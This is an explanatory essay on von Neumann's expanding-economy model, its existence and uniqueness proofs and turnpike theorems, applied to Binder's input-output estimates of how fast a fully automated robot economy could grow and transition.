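# Von Neumann's expanding economy model and the growth of a fully automated economy

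## The model and the proof that it has one maximal growth rate

The von Neumann model of an expanding economy is a mathematical model of an economy that makes everything it uses. For example, it uses steel to make machines, machines to mine ore, and ore to make steel. The mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) built the model to find out how fast such an economy can grow, which production methods it will use, and what its prices and interest rate will be. He proved that if the economy reinvests all output beyond what production itself needs, the available methods determine a single maximum rate of balanced growth, in which all goods increase at the same rate. Economists call this maximum the von Neumann growth rate.

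Von Neumann first read the paper to the mathematical seminar at Princeton in the winter of 1932. He presented it again in 1936 at the mathematician Karl Menger's colloquium in Vienna, and Menger published it in German in the proceedings for 1937. The economist Nicholas Kaldor, a friend from Budapest who edited the *Review of Economic Studies*, arranged the English translation, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). The German title had referred to "an economic system of equations" and a generalisation of a theorem in topology, but Kaldor wanted economists to read the paper. The paper is separate from von Neumann's later theory of self-reproducing automata, which concerns machines that copy themselves from a coded description.

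### Workers as a product

In the model, a process is a fixed recipe that turns stated amounts of some goods into stated amounts of others in one period. The intensity of a process is the scale at which the economy runs it. Von Neumann assumed constant returns, so that twice the inputs give twice the outputs, and that the natural factors of production, "including labour", can expand without limit. Workers consume only the necessities of life, which count among the inputs of the process that employs them, and all other income goes back into production. A process that takes longer than one period is represented as a chain of one-period processes linked by half-finished goods. Durable equipment is treated as both an input and an output. For example, a process that takes in a new lathe gives back its product and a lathe one year old, which counts as a different good.

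In this economy, more food and housing produce more labour at the same wage, without anyone deciding to work or to have children. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, find the same treatment of labour in Adam Smith and David Ricardo, who saw labour power as a kind of producible commodity whose supply followed the accumulation of capital. The model also assumes that land is not scarce. Ricardo told Malthus in 1814 that profits would never fall if every addition to capital came with more fertile land, and Kurz and Salvadori read von Neumann as assuming this. Production in the model may still need land and ore, but they are so plentiful that they cost nothing.

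David Champernowne, the Oxford economist whom Kaldor asked to explain the paper to less mathematical readers, had already given it this classical reading in *A Note on J. von Neumann's Article* (1945, reprinted in 1971). He thought the paper's "supreme merit" was its mathematical elegance. He also thought it would considerably interest economists, because it answered together questions they had seldom treated as one problem: which goods are free, which processes pay, how much of each good the economy makes, and what determines interest and growth.

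The labour assumption does not hold for people at any fast rate of growth. Populations grow by a few per cent a year at most, and a child takes nearly two decades to become a worker, however much food there is. Robots are made in factories, and electricity and spare parts take the place of the necessities of life. Under full automation, machines do all the work that production needs, including making machines, so labour becomes another produced good and the assumption becomes literally true. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts by replacing workers with robots in this way and estimates that such an economy could double in about a year. This replacement does not remove the limits on land and ore, which factories cannot make.

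Economists have disagreed about the paper's worth. In the late 1930s Richard Goodwin told Joseph Schumpeter that it was only mathematical ingenuity, and he later called this the greatest intellectual mistake of his career. The HET Website's *Von Neumann System* reprints the passage. Tjalling Koopmans, himself a leading mathematical economist, praised the paper's methods but took its influence as proof that a paper can contribute a great deal and still be "not very good economics". *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* (Zalai 2004) quotes the remark in full. Kurz and Salvadori reply that Koopmans judged the paper by the standards of neoclassical theory, which starts from given stocks of land, labour and capital and explains prices by their scarcity. Von Neumann had asked what an economy can reproduce, and they rate the paper very highly on that question. This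 is a fair defence of the question, but it does not show that the inputs of any actual economy are reproducible, which anyone applying the model has to establish separately.

### An economy of robots and machines

An example with two goods is enough to show where the growth rate comes from. Suppose making one robot uses up 0.2 robots and 0.3 machines, and making one machine uses up 0.4 robots and 0.1 machines. The economy starts with 400 robots and 300 machines.

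| Process | Output | Robots used up | Machines used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making robots | 800 robots | 160 | 240 |
| Making machines | 600 machines | 240 | 60 |
| Total | | 400 | 300 |

This plan uses up the starting stock exactly and leaves twice as many of each good. The next period can bring 1,600 robots and 1,200 machines. The expansion factor, the number by which every quantity is multiplied each period, is 2, which is a growth rate of 100% per period. The ratio of four robots to three machines is the economy's von Neumann ray, the mix of goods it must have to grow at the von Neumann growth rate.

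No plan can more than double the total number of items, because making a robot uses up half an item in all (0.2 + 0.3), and so does making a machine (0.4 + 0.1). Many plans do worse. Making robots and machines in equal numbers, for example, uses up 0.6 robots and 0.4 machines for each pair. Machines could then multiply by 2.5 but robots only by 1.67, and since balanced growth can be no faster than that of the slowest-growing good, this plan is limited to 1.67.

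That count valued a robot and a machine equally. Von Neumann's conditions do assign them equal prices in this economy, and the proof uses prices in the same way on a larger scale.

### The conditions on goods and processes

In general there are *n* goods and *m* processes. The processes may outnumber the goods, so comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns settles nothing. Process *i* at unit intensity uses up an amount aᵢⱼ of good *j* and yields an amount bᵢⱼ. The unknowns are the intensities x, the prices y, the expansion factor α and the interest factor β, which is one plus the rate of interest. Von Neumann set one condition for each good and one for each process:

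For every good *j*: α(a₁ⱼx₁ + … + aₘⱼxₘ) ≤ b₁ⱼx₁ + … + bₘⱼxₘ

For every process *i*: β(aᵢ₁y₁ + … + aᵢₙyₙ) ≥ bᵢ₁y₁ + … + bᵢₙyₙ

The condition on goods means that the next period's inputs, which are α times this period's, cannot exceed this period's output. A good in surplus is a free good, with a price of zero. The condition on processes means that no process earns more than the going interest on the cost of its inputs, since otherwise prices or the rate of interest would rise. A process that earns less makes a loss, and its intensity is zero.

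Suppose there is a second process for making robots, which uses up only 0.1 robots per robot made, but also 0.5 machines. With both prices at 1, its inputs cost 0.6, or 1.2 with interest at a factor of 2, and the robot is worth 1. The process loses 0.2 on every robot, so by the rule for processes it is not used. The original process breaks even, because its inputs cost 0.5, or 1 with interest. These prices lead producers to the right choice, because an economy that had only the second process for making robots would expand by a factor of about 1.83 instead of 2.

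### Why a solution exists

Von Neumann folded all these conditions into one function. For any intensities X and prices Y, it divides the value of all outputs by the value of all inputs:

φ(X, Y) = Σ bᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ ÷ Σ aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ

For fixed intensities, the prices that minimise this ratio put all their weight on the good that expands slowest, and the minimum is the fastest balanced growth those intensities permit. For fixed prices, the intensities that maximise the ratio use only the processes with the highest return, and the maximum is the lowest interest factor at which no process makes a profit. A solution of the model is a saddle point, a pair X, Y in which the prices minimise the ratio given the intensities and the intensities maximise it given the prices. In the robot economy, the saddle point is the four-to-three mix with equal prices, and the ratio there is 2.

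Whether every economy has such a point is hard to establish, because the intensities and the prices depend on each other. Von Neumann used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, according to which a continuous map from a solid ball, or any shape that one can deform into a ball, into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The idea is to map each set of intensities to the prices that correspond to it, and then map those prices to the intensities that correspond to them. Any set of intensities that this process leaves unchanged solves the problem.

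Brouwer's theorem needs a continuous map, but the answers can jump. A tiny change in the intensities may alter which good grows slowest, and all the weight in the prices then shifts from one good to another. Von Neumann averaged the answers over nearby points to get a continuous map, applied the theorem to it, and showed that the remaining error could be made as small as he liked. The pairs in which the prices fit the intensities form one closed and bounded set, and the pairs in which the intensities fit the prices form another. Since the two sets come arbitrarily close to each other, they must share a point, which is an exact solution.

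Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966), in *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, use an easier method. They guess a value of α and treat the numbers bᵢⱼ − αaᵢⱼ as the payoffs of a game in which one player picks processes, the other picks goods, and each gains what the other loses. If the guess is too low, the game favours the player who picks processes, and if it is too high, it favours the opponent. The method finds α by repeatedly halving the range of possible values until the game favours neither player. For the robot economy at α = 2, the payoffs are 0.6 and −0.6 for the robot process and −0.8 and 0.8 for the machine process. If the first player picks the robot and machine processes in the ratio of four to three, the average payoff is zero whichever good the opponent picks.

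### Why growth equals interest, and why there is only one rate

If we multiply the condition on each good by that good's price and add up the results, surplus goods drop out because their price is zero, and the value of output equals α times the value of inputs. If we multiply the condition on each process by its intensity and add up the results, loss-making processes drop out because their intensity is zero, and the value of output equals β times the value of inputs. Therefore α = β, provided that output has a positive value.

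The growth rate equals the interest rate because owners are assumed to reinvest everything, so capital grows by exactly what it earns. In the extended version on the HET Website, owners can consume part of their income, and the growth rate equals the interest rate times the share of income they save. If owners in the robot economy spent half of their 100% return, the economy would grow by 50% per period.

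To see that the rate is unique, suppose that an economy had two solutions, X₁, Y₁ with factor α₁ and X₂, Y₂ with factor α₂. The prices Y₁ minimise the ratio for X₁, and the intensities X₂ maximise it for Y₂, so

α₁ = φ(X₁, Y₁) ≤ φ(X₁, Y₂) ≤ φ(X₂, Y₂) = α₂

Exchanging the two solutions gives α₂ ≤ α₁ in the same way, so the two factors are equal. Several mixes or several price systems may satisfy the conditions, but they all have the same expansion factor. This factor need not exceed 1, because von Neumann allowed for methods so unproductive that the economy can only stand still or shrink.

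In paragraph 11, he described this number in two further ways. It is the greatest expansion factor that is technically possible, leaving prices aside, and the lowest interest factor at which some system of prices allows no process a profit, leaving quantities aside. The number depends only on the technology, so it would be the same whether competing firms or a single planner ran the economy. It applies to an economy that already has the right mix of goods, while the turnpike theorems deal with one that starts with a different mix.

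### One input that cannot grow

Suppose that making a machine also takes one hour of human work, and that people supply only 600 hours per period. The first period goes as before and yields 800 robots and 600 machines. In the second period the economy has enough goods to make 1,200 machines but enough human hours to make only 600. It can use the spare machines to make robots, which brings the number of robots to 1,800. Growth then stops, and every later period yields 600 machines and 1,800 robots. Production needs only 600 of those robots, so the rest are surplus and robots become a free good.

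Growth falls from 100% per period to zero, even though only one of the two processes needs people. If the supply of hours grew by 1% per period, the economy could sustain balanced growth of at most 1%.

The economy can escape this limit even if the substitute for human labor is inefficient. Suppose 0.2 extra robots replace the human hour, so that making a machine now uses up 0.6 robots and 0.1 machines. This process is worse than the old one when human hours are freely available, but an economy that uses it grows by a factor of about 1.73 every period, indefinitely.

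### Economies that split into parts

The proof of uniqueness requires every good to enter every process as an input or an output, a condition that no real economy meets. Von Neumann thought the restriction "not very far-reaching", since the amounts may be as small as one likes. Thompson, Kemeny and Morgenstern dropped it in *A Generalization of the von Neumann Model of an Expanding Economy* (1956). According to Zalai, they required only that every good is made by at least one process, that every process uses at least one good, and that total output has a positive value. Solutions still exist under these conditions, and the growth rate still equals the interest rate in each of them, but an economy can have several expansion factors. Their number never exceeds the number of goods or the number of processes, whichever is smaller.

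Several growth factors can arise when the economy contains an independent subset, which QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* defines as a group of goods that the economy can produce without consuming any good from outside the group. For example, if the robot economy also grows grain, and each unit of grain uses up 0.8 units of grain and 0.05 machines, grain cannot expand by more than a factor of 1.25 per period, however many machines the farms have. In one solution, all three goods grow by a factor of 1.25, and robots and machines are so abundant that they are free. In another, robots and machines double every period and the economy produces no grain. If the farms kept growing at their own rate while the machine sector doubled every period, their share of the economy would shrink towards zero.

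Hamburger and colleagues warn that a search for the highest growth rate will pick out the fastest-growing self-sufficient part of an economy, whatever that part produces. If rabbits breed faster than anything else grows, and need no other goods, the search returns the rabbits' growth rate, or "rabbit rate".

Zalai doubts that such multiple solutions matter economically. He argues that a state in which the goods people live on have no value could not last, and that economists should exclude it from the start. But he explicitly assumes that production requires labour, and under full automation it doesn't. Robots and machines that need no grain can keep doubling whether or not anyone grows it. A self-sufficient machine sector could then outgrow everything else, provided that its owners keep reinvesting.

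The self-sufficiency has to be complete. If each robot needs a tiny amount of grain, however small, the balanced growth factor of the whole economy drops from 2 to just under 1.25. If making a robot instead yields a tiny amount of grain as a by-product, the factor stays at 2. Von Neumann allowed amounts this small in both cases, so his restriction has a larger effect than he thought.

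## Growth rates computed from national input-output tables

Applying von Neumann's model to an actual economy requires knowing that economy's recipes. The closest thing to a national collection of recipes is the input-output table, an official record of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In the United States, the Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the answers. This takes years, so the latest detailed tables cover 2017. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) cites Leontief's 1945 projection of how much steel the country would need in 1950 as evidence that such tables can predict physical needs. The projection was right to within a couple of percentage points.

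### From purchases to a growth rate

Apart from exports, an industry's output has four uses. Other industries use up some of it as materials, some replaces worn-out equipment, some becomes new equipment, and households consume the rest. For the maximum growth rate, *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets exports and consumption to zero. If x is the list of all industries' yearly outputs and x′ is the speed at which those outputs are rising, then

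x = Ax + Dx + Bx′

The matrix A gives the materials that each industry uses up per dollar of output, and D gives the yearly replacement of its worn-out capital. B gives the stock of equipment and buildings that the industry must hold per dollar of yearly output. In balanced growth at rate g, x′ = gx. If v is the mix of outputs, this gives

g B v = (I − A − D) v

The right side is the output left over after materials and replacement (I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged). The left side is the new capital needed for growth at rate g.

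With a single good, the equation reduces to a division. Suppose a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment, and requires 80 cents of capital. Reinvesting the remaining 40 cents expands the capital at a rate of g = 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.5 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so a rate of 0.5 multiplies the economy by about 1.65 in a year, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate. For many interdependent industries, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees that only one growth rate is compatible with a mix in which every output is positive. Goods that no industry uses, such as toys, are excluded from the mix.

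Von Neumann's condition on goods leads to the same formula if equipment counts as both an input and an output, as it does in his model. Over a short time dt, the condition is

(1 + g dt)(B + A dt) v ≤ (B − D dt + I dt) v

For very short times this becomes g B v ≤ (I − A − D) v. The table has only one recipe per industry, so the inequality becomes an equation. Having a single recipe also removes the choice of method, which was half of von Neumann's problem. The equation still has matching prices, at which every industry earns the return g on its capital.

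### The American data

The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and Binder keeps the 398 for which they identify both a good and the industry that mainly makes it. He takes the capital stocks from official statistics on equipment and structures, then adds roads, water systems and public power plants, which private industry needs but does not own. These additions raise the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

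The entries are in dollars, although the model concerns physical goods. If each industry sold one uniform good at one price, this would not alter g, because changing the units from tons to dollars rescales all three matrices in the same way. But a dollar of electronics bought by a toolmaker may contain quite different things from a dollar of electronics bought by a carmaker, and the table treats them as the same. The capital data are also coarse, which matters because the growth rate is very sensitive to B. The official figures give capital per dollar of output for only about 70 broad industries, and each of the 398 detailed industries is assigned the figure for its group.

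Many machines stand idle for much of the week. Running plants for longer reduces the capital they need per dollar of output, but not the materials or energy. A ton of steel still takes the same ore and electricity. Binder uses the Census Bureau's survey of plant capacity to compare four levels of use. One of these is emergency utilization, in which all plants run around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. He expects a robot economy to operate between that level and the theoretical limit of running nonstop, 168 hours a week.

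| Use of plants | Free labour | Central labour costs | Tenfold labour costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency utilization | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

All figures are annual growth rates. Even at current utilization with free labour, the modelled economy doubles in 1.1 years. Today's economy uses the same recipes but grows far more slowly. Binder explains that this is because it consumes about four-fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them.

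### What it costs to replace the workers

Labour still has a cost under full automation, because the robots and computers have to be built. Binder adds both as new industries and makes every other industry buy from them in proportion to its wage bill. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly around the clock, so it replaces about four full-time workers. At a wage of $30 an hour, the robot pays for itself in six weeks.

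Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires computing. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many. The server costs $275,000, or about $425,000 with its share of the data centre's building, cooling, power supply and networking. Since people work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, one server running all year can replace about 130 workers.

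Replacing a worker who earns $70,000 a year therefore takes about $7,500 worth of robots and $3,300 worth of data centres, which together come to less than a sixth of one year's wages. This is why central labour costs lower the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56 at current utilization. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Most of the capital is still the factories and machines that production needs no matter who operates them.

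At ten times the cost, replacing the same worker takes more than a year and a half's wages. Binder's table shows that this increase lowers the growth rate at emergency utilization by about two-fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46, although he writes that it would not affect growth significantly. The doubling time would rise from 0.88 to 1.5 years, which is still extremely fast growth by any historical standard. The tenfold case deserves to be taken seriously because humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although makers produce them in small numbers with much custom engineering. Carlsmith's plausible range for computing also spans four orders of magnitude. Binder had already recalibrated both industries on 9 May 2026 to make them more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

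Binder's central case assumes robots that are produced in the same numbers as cars and controlled by an AI that can do any human job. Present-day robots are far from this. *What work can robots do?* (Anthropic, 2026) finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but cost no more than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. These figures bear mainly on when full automation might arrive, whereas the input-output calculation starts only after it has. Vasco Grilo drew this distinction when reposting a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). Grilo thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but has shown very little about how likely it is.

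### An economy of builders and toolmakers

The solution of the equation also gives the von Neumann ray, which is very different from what the US makes now.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share on the von Neumann ray |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

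Machinery's share rises 16-fold because nearly every industry, including machinery makers, needs machines to expand. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, since relative prices would change a lot.

The recipes might shift too. They describe average plants in 2017 serving existing customers, but the calculation applies them to an economy in which machinery is one of the two largest industries. The US machinery industry makes lawnmowers and air conditioners as well as lathes, and a fast-growing economy would need mostly lathes, whose recipe may be better or worse than the average. Binder points out that much larger production runs would probably cut costs. Shortages of particular components would raise them, and the tables could hide such shortages. For example, a bottleneck in the most advanced chips might not show up within a broader electronics category. Binder doubts that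 chips would hold growth back, because they make up a small part of the capital required, but he has not studied them in detail.

### Why delays cost more when growth is fast

The equation so far treats a new factory as useful the moment its materials exist. Suppose instead that each dollar of capital produces *a* dollars of new capital per year, and that new capital takes T years to enter service. The capital entering service today comes from the output of T years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(gT). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

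g = a e^(−gT)

If *a* is 0.8 and the wait is half a year, the economy grows at 0.59 a year, about a quarter less than it would without the wait. If *a* doubles to 1.6 and the wait stays the same, growth rises only to 0.98, nearly two-fifths less than it would be without the wait. When the wait is long compared with the doubling time, even large improvements in productivity add little to growth.

Measured capital costs already include some interest during construction, but too little for this economy. At 5% interest, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of a building. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, the same wait multiplies the cost almost fivefold, because the materials could have gone into quicker projects and grown in the meantime. Binder raises the capital requirements in B to account for this. The increase depends on the growth rate, so he guesses a rate, solves the equation,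 and repeats with the new answer until the guess and the answer agree.

With central labour costs, emergency utilization and no wait for equipment, a one-year wait for structures lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.60, and a two-year wait lowers it to 0.49. The average wait is only about half the construction time, because builders install materials throughout the project. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder's main case has an average wait of six months for structures, which corresponds to about a year of building, and one month for equipment. This is fairly cautious for an economy in which construction runs day and night.

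In the full calculation at emergency utilization, the growth rate is 0.85 per year with free labour. It falls to 0.79 when robots and computers are included, to 0.70 with costlier mining and a replacement for fossil fuels, and to 0.59 with delays. At 0.59, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if it reinvests everything. With all these changes at current utilization, the growth rate is 0.45 and the doubling time is about 1.5 years.

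### The same calculation for other countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation at current utilization for 18 OECD countries, using the OECD's tables of 45 broad industries. He set aside Ireland, where multinationals book profits on production elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look faulty. Growth rates for the other 16 range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with a mean of 0.54. The US rate is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 from the detailed American table.

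Binder attributes the gap to the broader categories, which average together industries that need much capital and industries that need little. This is plausible, but the two calculations also use different capital statistics and different methods of working out what the capital consists of, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the categories. The results make it unlikely that the fast rate is peculiar to American industry or accounting. They are weaker evidence on whether average recipes would hold in a transformed economy, because all 18 cases assume this. The cases also exclude China, the world's largest manufacturer, for which he found no reliable data.

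### Production without people on site

The 2017 recipes still include much that only human workers need. A mining company buys lunches, rents offices, runs a payroll department and uses trucks with driver's cabs. In Part 3 of the series, Binder removes such items from the table row by row. Removing offices, both as buildings and as rent, saves the most. Some rows require guesswork. Lawyers and accountants, for example, spend part of their time on staff matters and part on questions an automated firm would still have to settle.

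These cuts raise the growth rate at emergency utilization from 0.68 to 0.88. The starting figure is higher than Part 1's 0.59 because Part 3 leaves out the extra mining and energy costs and uses the shortest demonstrated building times for each industry, with no time for permits. Comparing 0.88 with 0.59 would therefore overstate the effect of the cuts.

Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment would also help. Suppose one machine costs $100 and loses $5 of its value each year, while a flimsier one that does the same work costs $80 and loses $10. At 5% interest, the sturdy machine costs $10 a year in interest and wear, and the flimsy one costs $14. At 80%, the sturdy machine costs $85 and the flimsy one $74. Today's firms are right to build equipment that lasts decades, but an economy that doubles every year would grow about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine's later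 years would add almost nothing to its value.

How far engineers could take this is very uncertain. Binder's upper estimates come from the AI model Claude, which judged how much of each kind of capital good could be made lighter or less durable. No measurements support these judgements. Binder also wrote the appendices to both parts with heavy AI assistance, and he describes them as less polished than the main text. They contain the equations, the matching of data sources and the OECD comparison. The growth-rate equation is standard and easy to check by hand, but it is hard to check the hundreds of decisions about individual rows.

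A third change brings average plants part of the way to the standard of the best, and a fourth lets industries use more labour in place of machines. All four together raise the rate to 1.28, or to 1.41 with Claude's upper estimates for equipment. Binder is most confident about removing what exists only for human staff. He says the figures for substituting labour should not be taken too seriously, because economists have measured such substitution only for small changes in wages, whereas robots and computers would cut the cost of labour to about 8% of today's wages.

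### Recipes from 1947 to 2017

American input-output tables go back to 1947, and the free-labour growth rate they imply has more than halved since then. It fell despite seventy years of technical progress because most of that progress saved labour. Industry replaced workers with more and better machines, which raised both output per worker and the capital needed per unit of output. When labour is nearly free, the extra capital needed slows growth, and the higher output per worker does little to offset it.

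Suppose two steel mills have the same output. The old one has $1 million of machinery and 50 workers, and the new one has $5 million of machinery and 5 workers. At $70,000 per worker, annual wages are $3.5 million at the old mill and $350,000 at the new one, so the new mill is clearly the better investment. If about $11,000 of robots and computing replaces each worker, the old mill needs about $1.55 million of capital and the new one about $5.05 million. The economy can then build three mills of the old design for less than the cost of one new mill, and produce three times as much steel.

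Binder therefore allows any combination of recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. This restores the choice of method in von Neumann's model, with more processes than goods. Binder then finds the largest g at which some combination of recipes can supply all its own inputs. The calculation uses a linear program, which finds the best plan under a set of linear limits, and the same kind of halving search that Hamburger and colleagues used. Adding recipes can never lower the maximum, since they can be left unused.

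He compares the five economies to islands that can trade only goods that have changed little. Of the 398 industries, 97 make such goods. Everything else has to come from the same year as the recipe, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also needs 1972 construction and lawyers. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to the others. The program takes many heavy industrial goods from the oldest tables and much of the machinery from 1987.

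The growth rate is 1.12 a year if the islands trade only goods that Binder can compare in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and he removes what exists only for human staff. It reaches 1.69 to 1.84 with all 97 goods, better-run plants and shorter-lived equipment. His central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

The lower end of that range has better support. For many machines, Binder has to compare 1987 with 2017 using inflation-adjusted sales, and a price index can easily miss improvements in quality. A program that picks the cheapest recipe will also tend to choose recipes that look cheap because of data errors, and this bias grows with the number of goods. The 1.12 figure relies least on such comparisons, though it also omits the rising cost of mining and energy.

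## Getting from today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The American economy's mix of goods is far from the mix on the von Neumann ray. Changing it takes time and resources that could have gone directly into producing what people finally want. According to the turnpike theorems, the change is still worth making if the plan is long enough. Under the best plan, the economy moves close to the ray early, stays there for nearly the whole time, and turns towards the final goal only near the end.

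Paul Samuelson conjectured this in an unpublished memorandum in 1949. He, Robert Dorfman and Robert Solow named the result in their 1958 book *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*. They compared the fastest balanced growth to an American toll highway, "a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads", which is always worth a detour if the trip is long enough. Their proof covered only two goods and plans that start near the ray, and it had a gap. Radner (1973) proved a stronger result for any number of goods in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, first published in 1961. He showed that the best plan is away from the ray for at most a fixed number of periods, regardless of the plan's length.

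### Why a long plan stays near the ray

Radner's proof compares the best plan with a very simple one, and values all goods at the equilibrium prices of von Neumann's model.

1. At these prices no process returns more than α times the value of its inputs, where α is the expansion factor on the ray. The total value of the economy's goods can therefore multiply by at most α each period.
2. If the economy's production differs from the ray by more than some chosen margin, part of it makes a loss at these prices. Total value then multiplies by at most δα, where δ is less than 1 and depends only on the margin.
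3. The simple plan discards whatever does not fit the ray and lets the rest grow by a factor of α every period. After T periods it scores cα^T on the final goal, where c depends on the starting stock and the goal but not on T.
4. The best plan must score at least as well. If it spends τ periods outside the margin, and V is the value of the starting stock, then

cα^T ≤ value of the best plan's final stock ≤ δ^τ α^T V

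(This requires scaling the prices so that a stock's value is never below its score.) The factor α^T cancels, which leaves δ^τ ≥ c/V. Suppose c is a tenth of V and each period away from the ray loses a fifth of the value, so that δ is 0.8. Then the best plan can spend at most ten periods away from the ray, however long the plan lasts.

Radner names two conditions as the most restrictive. The first is that the ranking of final stocks must not depend on scale, so that someone who prefers one mix to another still does when both are twice as large. The second is that only production along the ray may break even at the equilibrium prices. The proof also needs a starting stock with some of every good on the ray, and a goal under which the goods produced on the ray have value. The robot economy that also grows grain fails the last condition if the goal is grain, because its fastest growth involves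 no grain, and without seed grain it cannot switch to farming at the end.

### Aiming for machines

The economy of robots and machines doubles every period when it has four robots for every three machines. Suppose the goal is to have as many machines as possible at the end. The economy should then make only machines in the last period. Each new machine uses up 0.4 robots and 0.1 machines, so the economy should start that period with 4 robots per machine. To produce that mix without leftovers, it needs 0.92 robots per machine one period earlier. Going further back, the required ratios are 1.55, 1.26 and 1.37, which alternate above and below the ray's ratio of 1.33 and get closer to it.

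For an economy that starts with 400 robots and 300 machines and has five periods, the best plan is as follows.

| Periods completed | Robots | Machines | Robots per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 293 (7 left unused) | 1.37 |
| 1 | 772 | 614 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1,685 | 1,086 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 2,661 | 2,882 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8,869 | 2,217 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 22,173 | |

The total number of items can at most double each period, so no plan could end with more than 22,400. An economy that stayed exactly on the ray for four periods and then made only machines would run short of robots and finish with 16,000.

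A worse starting mix leaves the economy permanently smaller than it would have been. With 600 robots and 100 machines, the economy has to leave 463 robots idle in the first period, and it finishes with about 7,570 machines, a third as many as with the better mix. Longer plans also finish with about a third as many, so the bad start does not lower the long-run growth rate.

This economy does not meet Radner's second condition. Both processes exactly double the value of their inputs, so making robots and machines in the wrong ratio loses value only when it leaves some of them unused. An economy that started with 410 robots and 290 machines and used all its stock every period would have 1,950 robots and 3,650 machines after three periods. It could not then use all those machines, because even making nothing but robots takes only 1.5 machines for each robot used.

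Input-output models with one recipe per industry have the same feature, since every industry breaks even at the equilibrium prices. They need a different theorem, which Tsukui supplied in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System* (1966). Under this theorem, for most of its duration, an efficient plan uses only processes that break even at von Neumann's prices, and the prices that would guide the plan also stay near von Neumann's. Two years later Tsukui applied the theorem to Japan's input-output tables, and the Japanese government used the resulting model in its planning.

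In *A Nonlinear Open von Neumann Model and Its Application*, Csernatony, Ligeti and Medvegyev (1984) adapted the model for Hungarian planning. They added foreign trade, taxes, subsidies, and spending on health and education, and set upper and lower limits on each sector's activity. They mainly wanted to keep the economy in balance, so they say little about how fast an economy could change its mix of activities.

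Production methods would also change during a real transition, and the ray would move with them. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, extended the value-loss argument to economies that change over time, which may have no balanced path. Good plans then converge towards one another instead of towards a fixed ray. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, found conditions under which the prices associated with efficient plans also converge when methods vary. The economist Emil Panek proved that when technology approaches a limit, a best plan that reaches the turnpike stays on it, except perhaps in the last period. None of these theorems gives the number of years an actual economy would need for the transition.

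### A simulated transition from the American economy

Binder estimates that number in Part 2 of his series, starting with a simple calculation. Investors put a share s of current GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests all its own output and grows at the von Neumann rate g. If a dollar of yearly output requires k dollars of capital, the sector matches the existing economy after

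t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

With g at 0.6 and k at 3, this takes 4.5 years if s is 13%, roughly the share of American GDP now invested in physical capital. If s is only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Binder's figures are about five and twelve years. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only eight years because the sector builds most of its own capital.

The main simulation is a linear program over 71 industries, because the version with 398 was too slow to solve. At every moment, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. New capital comes from the output left after materials, replacement of worn-out equipment, and consumption. Binder holds consumption and net exports at today's level so that living standards don't fall. The von Neumann rates are slightly lower with 71 industries than with 398. They are 0.53 with central labour costs at current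 utilization and 0.71 at emergency utilization.

Industries grow at very different speeds, so Binder measures the size of the economy by the output of utilities, which are mostly electricity. Every other industry needs energy, and utilities expand the slowest of the industries that matter for growth.

| Utilities output | Free labour, current utilization | Central labour costs, current utilization | Central labour costs, emergency utilization |
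|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

At emergency utilization the three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. On the ray a doubling would take just under one year, so by the third doubling the economy is growing almost that fast.

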